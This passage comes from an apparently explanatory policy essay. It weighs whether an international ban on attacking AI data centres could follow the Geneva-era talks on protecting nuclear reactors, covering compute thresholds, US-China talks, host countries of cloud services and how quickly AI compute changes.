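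A high threshold would therefore mainly protect American sites. Countries with little compute could object, as developing countries with small reactors did in Geneva. A country that fears the leader in AI would have a stronger objection, because the ban would take away its means of stopping the leader while protecting little of its own compute. Some American analysts also have doubts, because they want to keep the option of intervening against China.

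But China also has large data centres to lose, much as India and Pakistan in 1988 each had nuclear plants that the other could bomb. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The two governments could use that channel to exchange lists of a few sites and promise not to attack them, without defining peaceful use. This is an inference from the South Asian case, and neither government is known to have proposed it.

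Such an agreement would not protect countries that host other people's computers. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud services may run in a neutral country, which could tempt an enemy to strike far from the fighting. The Emirates and Bahrain had little say in how foreign armies might use Amazon's network, but the drones hit their territory. One of these host countries may have the most reason to take the role Sweden had in the Geneva talks.

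### How the comparison can mislead

The case for protecting reactors began with the radioactive material an attack would release, sometimes across borders. Bombing the New Carlisle data centre would cause a large financial loss and perhaps kill staff, but it would not make part of Indiana uninhabitable. Neighbouring countries would have less reason to demand a special rule, and the ordinary law of war might be enough if armies followed it. However, losing a shared cloud service can affect customers in other countries, and the number of people affected could be large even if few of them die.

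Unlike Lidgard, who feared the consequences of destroying a reactor, Yudkowsky and Soares fear what will happen if nobody stops certain data centres. For anyone who shares their view, an unconditional ban on attacks would protect the danger itself. These data centres are more like enrichment plants than power stations, because the attacker wants to destroy a capability and expects little harm to spread from the ruins. That comparison suggests a less hopeful outcome, since the Geneva drafters never managed to include enrichment plants, and Israel and the United States bombed some in 2025.

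Computing can also move, since a company can copy data and models to another country in advance. The next military systems may avoid large sites. A 2026 opinion article on Defense.info describes the Pentagon's next cloud contract as a way to spread AI into contested areas instead of concentrating it in a few fixed facilities. A list of protected large buildings could cover mainly civilian computing, while armies' machines travel with their troops. That might be a good result, because a government gives up little by promising not to attack a site with no military value.

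The Geneva talks are also only one case, and an unusual one in some ways. Delegates tied the ban to a treaty on a weapon that nobody had. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so governments have stronger reasons to take the issue seriously than they did in Geneva. Data centres also have private owners, who had no seat in those talks. Amazon, for example, could separate its military customers from its civilian ones without waiting for a treaty, if its customers would pay for it.

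The clearest difference is that AI compute changes faster than nuclear facilities did. The types of nuclear site that mattered hardly changed in twelve years of talks. If the recent trend continues, the computing capacity of the largest data centre will double about three times during even a two-year negotiation. Drafters would therefore do better to agree on how to set a threshold than on a number. The superintelligence draft does this by letting the head of its agency change some limits immediately for thirty days, after which a fifteen-member council must approve the change by majority vote. Under Geneva's consensus rule, any one member could have blocked such a change.
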